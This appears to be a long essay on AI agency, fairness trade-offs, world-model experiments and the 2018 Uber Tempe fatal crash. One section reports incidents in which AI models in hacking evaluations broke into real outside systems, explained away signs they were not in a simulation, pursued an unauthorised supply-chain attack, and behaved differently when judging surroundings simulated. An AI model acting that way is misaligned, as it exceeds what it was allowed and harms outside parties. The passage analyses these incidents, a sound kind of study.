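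As Farrell and Shalizi explain, training for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations for better results in common ones. People who seldom appear in the training corpus therefore tend to get worse results, and the model's output may not show this. If a model is right about 98% of scans from a group that makes up 95% of patients, and about 70% of scans from everyone else, its overall accuracy is 96.6%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would have little reason to worry. Mitrokhov (2024), in *Between world models and model worlds*, describes a similar problem with the largest models, whose developers present data from the internet as if it were the world, although it is partial and belongs to particular cultures and times.

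Whether a comment is labeled toxic depends on who rates it, which matters for people who write in African American English. Suppose 30% of the available raters know that a phrase in this dialect is friendly banter, and the other 70% take it for an insult. If three raters chosen at random vote on each comment, the majority will recognize the banter about 22% of the time. With eleven raters, that falls to about 8%. Using more raters is usually considered an improvement, and it does make the labels more consistent, but here it also causes more friendly comments to be labeled toxic.

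De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, start from the fact that organisations have limited resources for acting on predictions. If a clinic can follow up *k* patients, what matters is how many of the *k* highest-scoring patients need follow-up. They treat the choice of *k* as a political and institutional decision. They treat the choice of a fairness criterion the same way, citing proofs that some criteria cannot all be satisfied at once.

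An example shows why. Two forums each have 1,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules on the first forum and 100 on the second. On both, a filter catches 80% of the posts that break the rules, and 80% of the posts it removes broke them. On the first forum it removes 500 posts, including 100 of the 500 harmless ones, or 20%. On the second it removes 100 posts, including 20 of the 900 harmless ones, or about 2%. The filter is equally accurate on both forums by two reasonable measures, yet a harmless post is nine times as likely to be removed on the first. Unless the filter made no mistakes, the platform could equalize the removal of harmless posts only by making one of the other two measures unequal.

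Ober and Tasioulas propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would forbid AI from making some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. A user whose post disappears may notice and complain, but a patient whom a model wrongly scores as low risk may never learn of the score. Appeals also cost money, and the organisation that pays for them has a reason to keep them short. The remote worker who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was a "human in the loop". Mühlhoff doubts that this arrangement gives much protection, because in practice people lack the time.

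### Large models as social technologies

Farrell and Shalizi give a general reason to doubt that even a careful designer could make all these choices neutrally. They describe a model as a *coarse-graining*, a simplified description that leaves out most of the detail so that people can act on the rest, and different simplifications help different groups.

Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Suppose a grade begins at quality 60. The owner of a grain elevator buys one bushel of quality 80 at that grade's price and one of quality 40 at a lower price, mixes them, and sells both bushels at the grade's price. The grades made trade easier for everyone, but the elevator owners kept the gains from mixing. Farmers felt cheated and found it hard to organise against a system that looked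 purely technical.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues apply this approach to large language and image models. They compare the models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses a vast amount of detail about production into one number. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

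On this view, it matters who owns the systems. Writers want publishers to pay well for their work and publishers want to get it cheaply, though each needs the other. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to intensify this conflict, because a few owners control systems that draw on almost everybody's writing. They leave open whether the models will make culture more uniform. The models are most accurate about what is common in their data, which favours uniformity, but people might also use them to combine perspectives that rarely appear together.

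The argument clearly applies to a language model that moderates posts. An X-ray classifier is a mixed case, because its images record patients' lungs but its labels come from reports that radiologists wrote. The argument fits robotaxis least well, because Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with robots and other "more agentive systems" that try to perceive and act on a changing world. That contrast has become less sharp now that developers connect language models to software and let them carry out long tasks.

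A thing can be both a social technology and an agent. Corporations are clear examples of social technologies, and the law treats them as agents. To rule out agency, Farrell and colleagues also need their claim that large models cannot build new models of the world, revise them in light of evidence and design new goals. That claim is about capacities, so experiments can test it.

### An ethical stance and a theory of agency

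Mühlhoff wants people to see AI systems as "assemblages", networks of machines, companies, workers and users, instead of looking for intelligence inside a robot or a chatbot. He presents this view as an ethical stance, not a rival theory of what AI is. It is "not favoured because it is truer", but because it helps people ask where the belief in AI agency came from and who profits from it. He sees no point in dismissing that belief as flawed.

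If so, most of the supposed conflict disappears. Advice to look at the company cannot show that a robotaxi lacks the capacities on Chai and Railton's list, just as advice to study an army does not show that soldiers never act. Firms profit from people believing the agency view, but that does not make it false, just as vaccines still work even though drug companies profit from the belief that they do. Profit is a reason to examine the evidence for a belief more closely, and then to judge the belief on that evidence.

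However, Mühlhoff breaks his own rule by taking a side on what AI is. He remarks in passing that anthropomorphising AI is "metaphysically wrong (which it is)", and gives no argument for this in the manifesto. Even so, a defender of the agency view could agree that AI systems are not like people and still hold that some of them are agents to a small degree.

If people adopt a stance for its effects, we should judge it by those effects. Mühlhoff says that an ambitious ethics of AI would focus on aligning the companies that build AI, not the systems. But a company with excellent intentions could still train a system that does something nobody there wanted, and the better the system plans, the more serious this could be. Calling a system an instrument of those who set its target implies that it does roughly what they intended, and power analysts need evidence about how the system behaves before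 they can say that.

### What would count against the power explanation

The claim that every choice has winners and losers is true almost whatever a platform does, so it doesn't explain why a platform raises or lowers its threshold. If the threshold goes up, the targets of abuse lose, and if it goes down, harmless posters lose. Farrell and Shalizi make a related complaint that the social study of technology often focuses more on how systems reflect power than on giving detailed mechanisms.

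A narrower claim can fail. It says that a system hurt certain people because those who chose its target had different interests, and that the outcome would have changed if the people it hurt had had a say. The rival explanation is bad engineering, meaning that the developers tried to serve everyone and made a mistake. The two lead to different expectations:

| What to check | Bad engineering | Power |
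|---|---|---|
| The firm trains a better model on the same target | The harm shrinks | The harm stays or grows |
| Someone finds a cheap fix | The firm adopts it promptly | The firm waits until the harm costs it something |
| The people affected choose the target | Much the same failure | A different outcome |
| Internal records from before launch | Nobody saw the problem | Someone saw it and accepted it |

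A moderation model might have as its target the number of user reports a post will receive. If one group's opponents organised to report its posts, those posts could draw twice as many reports as equally harmful posts by other people. A model that predicted reports perfectly would reproduce the whole gap, while a less accurate one might reproduce less of it. Changing the target might therefore help the group, but adding more training data would not.

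The choice of that target could often fairly be called an engineering mistake too. The two explanations can also combine, when a mistake starts a harm and power keeps it going. A harm falling on people with little influence is weaker evidence of the role of power than it looks, because honest mistakes also often fall on small groups, which supply little data. A software release that makes cars misjudge school buses looks like a plain mistake unless records show that someone weighed the risk and accepted it.

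Some of Winner's examples meet these standards better than others. McCormick's machines are strong evidence that the motive was power, since they were worse at their job and he said he wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". The tomato harvester worked well, so bad engineering can't explain its uneven effects, but those effects aren't evidence of anyone's motives.

Winner's most famous example is his weakest. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, had about 200 overpasses on Long Island made too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to interviews in Robert Caro's biography of Moses, including one with a planner almost half a century after the events. He concluded that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted*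 (1999), Joerges denied setting out to disprove Winner's account.

He was also interested in how the story changed as scholars repeated it. In one later version, the parkways were the only roads to the beaches, which Winner never said. A low bridge stops a tall bus whatever its builder intended, but it keeps people from a beach only if they have no other way to get there. Testing the story therefore requires good testimony about Moses's motives and a map of the other routes to judge the bridges' effect.

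### Whether repairing bias helps

Mühlhoff sharply criticizes researchers who measure and correct bias in AI systems for providing a "welcome (free) service" to an industry that should do the work itself. He also objects to calling harms "bugs", because this suggests that a corrected version would be acceptable and distracts people from asking whether they want the technology at all.

The obvious reply is that repairs can change what happens to people. A US health-cost score became less biased when researchers retrained it on a target that took illness into account. De Unánue and Sobrino describe a system intended to reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial. Its developers found that it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the rule court services already used. De Unánue and Sobrino also cite Kit Rodolfa and colleagues' finding, from several public-policy projects,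 that making a model fairer often reduced its accuracy by almost nothing. An organisation that refuses a repair can therefore seldom justify this by saying that the model would become less accurate.

These examples come from supporters of the approach, since De Unánue and Sobrino draw on their own years of work in the same programme of projects. Outperforming an existing rule also shows little if the rule was bad. De Unánue and Sobrino would answer that people will live under the existing rule if nobody deploys the model.

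Mühlhoff's complaint that the service is free is about who should pay, and a regulator could address it by charging companies for audits. His more serious criticism is that repairs delay larger decisions. This could be true, and one could check it by looking for laws that stalled after a company announced a fix, but he gives no such case in the manifesto. He also leaves room for some bias research, since he says it backfires unless researchers confront the profits behind the harm.

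Winner thought that later choices about a technology's design could matter as much as the decision to adopt it. Engineers added electronic sorters to the tomato harvester long after growers had adopted it, and this changed the machine's effects on wealth and power in California farming. People who cannot get a system withdrawn may still be able to get its target or threshold changed. A change that keeps someone out of jail before trial is worthwhile even if people still disagree about whether the system should be used at all.

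## Experiments on whether a trained system has a model of its surroundings

Researchers can test parts of the agency view directly by changing what a robotaxi's actions lead to and seeing whether it drives differently, or by looking inside its software for something that works like a map. Neither test requires a theory of mind. The results are evidence about the agency view's claims on representation and goals, but not about whether the car has a stake in anything, so they don't affect the enactive objection.

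### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) if its actions had affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters leave the cheese alone but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that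 has had time to learn about the ice will then head left to end up on the right, because it still wants the cheese but its movements have different effects.

A thermostat does not adjust when the effect of its actions changes. Suppose it switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, and an electrician replaces the heater with a cooling unit. The thermostat will still switch the unit on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built a thermostat that switches on when the room is warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

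They say the same of a reinforcement learner whose training has ended, and the same reasoning applies to a frozen image classifier. Suppose a classifier scores X-rays for pneumonia, and hospital software moves high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. If a technician reverses the queue by mistake, a high score now delays the patient. The classifier still gives every scan the same score as before, so it fails the test while in use.

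During training, the consequence of an output is instead its score against the label. If the engineers had reversed the scoring rule, the same training procedure would have produced a classifier that gives low numbers to scans with pneumonia. The classifier together with its training procedure therefore passes the test, but only for the training score. The procedure would not have responded to the reversed queue, because no information about the queue reaches it. A system that adapts to what happens to patients has to include the engineers, who might hear about the delays and fix the software.

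Butlin would disagree, since he counts a frozen reinforcement learner as an agent but not a classifier trained on labels. Kenton and colleagues' version suits the instrument view better than they may have intended, because they hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Some frozen systems are harder to classify. A robotaxi might estimate the grip of a wet road and brake earlier without any retraining. Whether its policy has changed or the same policy has received a new input depends on how the experimenter draws the causal diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops this into a general objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which requires labelling some variables as "mechanisms" that set how other variables behave, but does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. An experimenter can draw essentially the same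 situation with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent in only one of the diagrams. The paper also notes that the method is theoretical and not ready to run on real systems. The basic experiment of changing an action's effects and watching what happens remains valid despite these criticisms, provided that the experimenter states what was inside the boundary and what the system had a chance to learn.

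### What a general agent must have learned

A system could pass this test by trial and error, without anything like a map. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because a machine can sense the world directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have such a model if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks.

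The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and does not choose at random. People can give it goals that consist of a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may be told to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

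Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that an outsider who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is flawless up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.2. For an agent that is flawless up to depth 5,001, the limit is 0.01.

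The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door.

1. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can make one opening move and then have the door open at most *r* times in *n* pushes, or make a different opening move and have the door open more than *r* times.
2. The robot cannot change how sticky the door is, so all it can do is pick the likelier outcome. Its opening move reveals which one it picked.
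3. Start with *r* at 0 and raise it one step at a time. At first a good agent bets on "more than *r*", and at some point it switches to "at most *r*".
4. The switch comes near the typical number of openings, so dividing *r* by *n* gives an estimate of the probability.

With ten pushes and a door that opens 70% of the time, "more than 6" has a probability of about 65%, so the robot chooses it. At *r* = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 62%, so the robot switches. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher. By repeating this for every state and action, we could build a full table of how the environment works from the agent's choices alone, so the agent's policy must contain this information.

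Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent that did not meet their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent completely failed some goals at every depth they tested. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to every system that performs its task well. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent only ever has to bring about the right next state, its choices need not contain any information about the probabilities. It has to pick the best action, but it doesn't have to estimate how good that action is. An X-ray classifier is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because it is never given sequences of goals. The error limit is also too loose to show that an agent has modelled rare events, which include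 many of the events that matter most in traffic. If something happens once in a thousand times, the limit for a flawless agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so such an agent could behave as if the event never happened.

Richens and colleagues add that they proved only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also assumed that the agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and allows agents to act at random, as long as δ is below one half.

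This result is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without any sign that it has done so. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent can succeed by making a sensible opening move and then wandering at random. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals mention only what it can observe need not know what is hidden from it. These limitations matter for a robotaxi, which has to arrive on time and cannot see behind parked vans. The theorems give a good reason to expect world models in very general agents, but they do not establish that any particular car has one.

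### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks like those used in language models had a model of their surroundings. They trained the networks to give directions in Manhattan. To make the training data, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a sequence of compass directions, and the networks never saw the map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from nearly shortest routes, and one from 91 million random routes.

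All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they proposed was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the true shortest path. But legal moves are weak evidence that a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

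Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same corner as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same corner with the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both. The network trained on wandering routes passed this test about half the time, and the network trained on shortest routes about a tenth of the time. The map they reconstructed from the first network's directions had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

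They also simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The share of routes that remained valid fell as follows:

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map, but this now looks wrong for the network trained on wandering. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of that network and found a faithful map. They could identify the taxi's current position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also recovered which intersection comes next for 89% of the legal moves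 they tested.

A network may not use a position that can be read from it, so Beckmann and colleagues also tested what happened when they changed the position. They replaced the network's internal record of the taxi's location with that of another intersection, one move from the destination, and checked whether the next direction was right for the new location. In 200 trial scenes, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used a randomly chosen intersection. They also found an internal signal that tracks the direction of the destination, and when they fixed it to north, the taxi went north.

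The network makes mistakes because it loses track of where it is on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can replace it. This happens mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Training journeys typically began nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the impossible map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of journeys completed despite detours rose from 63% to 72%.

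The older conclusion holds up much better for the networks trained only on efficient routes. In the shortest-route network, 13% of intersections met the 90% standard, and 17% did in the network trained on nearly shortest routes, which was as large as the wandering one. Both had a working compass but a poor map. The wandering network was also trained on about three times as many examples as the larger of these two, so the kind of route may not explain the whole difference. But efficient routes all keep to a few good ways through the city, so a network trained only on them gets little practice at recovering from a wrong turn.

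Changing what the network is trained to predict also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the wandering data to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from this network was closer to the real one, and the network handled detours better. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that its network also handled detours better, even when trained on shortest-route data, though the test replaced only 1% of the turns.

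None of these networks drives a car, and robotaxi firms can give their software a street map. The experiments still matter because they distinguish between two faults that good performance hides. A system may have no map, or it may have one and lose track of its position on it, and the resulting mistakes can look much the same from outside. The remedies differ because a system with a sound map needs help finding its position rather than training on more streets.

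### Predicting orbits without knowing about gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts motion has learned the law behind it. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a network that already relied on the law should have learned the new task easily.

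Its answers were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on the distance between the planet and its sun.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to choices in the network's design and training. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis of the plane into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike to the network than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added small errors to the training data so that the network learned to handle its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received as input.

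When the network used 100 past positions, its internal activity contained the measurements of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, but the forces only roughly. The reverse was true when it used two. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to work out the next one, whereas fitting a curve takes many points. The network with the longer memory had in effect learned the astronomer Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and it made better long-range predictions. It would presumably do worse if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse.

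This was a simpler problem than the original, with a single planet and a fixed time step, and Liu and colleagues could find the forces only because they knew what to look for. They also examined what the network contained, while Vafa and colleagues tested how well it adapted to a new task, and a network could do well on one test and badly on the other. Even so, it no longer seems right to say that networks of this kind cannot learn the law. Designers decided how the network received positions and how many earlier positions it could use, and these decisions determined which account of the planets it learned.

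### Telling a test from the real thing

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during tests of its models' hacking skills. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had at first suggested that the models took these systems for part of the exercise, but it now concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence to the contrary. Fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to recognise the signs of a real system when they saw them without the rest of the episode. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude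 Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on).

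No system could tell a perfect simulation from the real world, because both would supply exactly the same inputs. In these cases, though, the fresh copies could often recognise the signs, so Mythos 5 seems to have had the ability to tell the difference without using it properly. This is a little like the taxi network, which lost track of its position despite having a good map, but the network's errors came from interference, while the model's errors favoured carrying on with the task.

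When a step failed, Mythos 5 tried another way to complete the exercise, so its behaviour depended on whether its actions helped with the task. It depended much less on whether they harmed outsiders. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the model was pursuing the exercise, and avoiding harm was at most a weak influence on what it did.

The incidents also show why such behaviour is hard to measure in advance. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but we cannot infer from it what they would do if they concluded that their surroundings were real.

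## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away, but the software repeatedly misidentified her and mispredicted her path.

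The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account. Uber changed the software before returning its cars to public roads, so the system described here is no longer in use, and its faults are not evidence about today's robotaxis.

### Classes and goals

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted each object's path from a *goal* that depended on the object's class and a *tracking history* of where the sensors had already found it.

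The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's way. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement.

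Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Suppose the lidar detects something six metres from the kerb and, a moment later, seven metres from it. If the class has stayed the same, the software can work out that the object is moving into the road. If the class has changed, the software treats it as a new object at seven metres, with no record of any movement. It can then predict the object's path only from the goal for the new class, which for a bicycle is to travel along the road rather than across it.

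### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, several times each | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane | Continued |
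| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

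The car did lose a little speed before the end, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Herzberg's movement was not hard to predict. She was about three metres from the kerb of the central median 5.6 seconds before impact, and about six metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left-hand through lane. Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would put her about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived. Judging by the width of the road, the car's lane ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres from the kerb. The sensors had therefore collected enough information to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead, but the software discarded that information each time it reclassified her.

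The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason in one passage, but says in another that the software could identify pedestrians and did not predict that they would cross there. Someone pushing a bicycle is hard to sort into either class, so "bicycle" was not an absurd label. A system that kept her tracking history could have predicted roughly where she was heading, however often it changed the label.

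### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called *jerk*). In an emergency, the software held back the braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this *action suppression*. The software did not alert the operator when this second began.

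If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If braking that hard could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking would make such collisions more likely. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might make technical sense in an experimental system, but it objected to combining this with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

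We can check how much room the car had. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres from the point of impact, almost four times the distance it needed. At 2.6 seconds it was about 50 metres away, based on its recorded speeds, which was still enough. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left and could no longer stop within its braking limits.

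This calculation assumes that the software decides instantly and that the brakes reach full force at once, but Uber's jerk limit made the brakes build up force gradually. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the stopping distance grows to about 41 metres. The car could still have stopped if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, but the latest it could have started was just over two seconds before impact.

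Because of the jerk limit, removing action suppression's one-second delay would have achieved fairly little on its own. If the car had braked at the full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, but with the jerk limit in force it would still have been going faster than 30 mph. The car lost most of its chances earlier, while the software was predicting that she would stand still or travel up the next lane.

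The car could have missed Herzberg by slowing down without stopping, because arriving later would have given her time to walk clear. Volvo had fitted the SUV with emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and speed. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

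Uber and Volvo said the Volvo system was switched off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Its records showed a television programme streaming to her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

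The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It traced these failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

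Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The ones they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It had not checked any recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, said the problem was that automation "performs remarkably well most of the time."

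The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and prosecutors treated the company and the operator differently. Fortune (2019) reported that an Arizona county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

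Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. According to Newsday (2023), they said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. One of them told the judge that a crash "was not a question of if but when" after Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

Elish (2019) described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* before prosecutors charged Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. Her other examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to a crew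 who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

Elish does not think this happens after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known it was malfunctioning, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. In Tempe, by contrast, video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days, and the police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault.

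The idea fits the criminal case better than it fits the NTSB's report, which attributed the crash to a wide range of causes. It also fits Vasquez less well than the pilots, because she had working brakes, a clear view and a simple instruction to watch the road. Some of the blame was hers. But Uber relied on her to do something people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact. She alone faced criminal charges, which did not reflect how much Uber had done to make the failure likely.

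### An agent with a poor model, or a company's decisions

A defender of the agency view can point out that the car was coupled to the street, tracked objects, predicted their movements and revised its own plans, including a plan to steer around Herzberg. It also predicted what other road users would do by attributing goals to them, a crude version of what Dennett says people do. On this reading, the car was an agent that acted on a bad model, as people sometimes do.

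But the software could attribute only goals from a short list, which it could not extend. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions, yet the list still did not include crossing there as a goal. This is close to what Jaeger means by a small world. Herzberg was in the car's Umwelt only in the sense that its sensors responded to her. The software had a class for objects it could not identify, but its designers had made it assume they were stationary, which is dangerous when the object is in the middle of a road.

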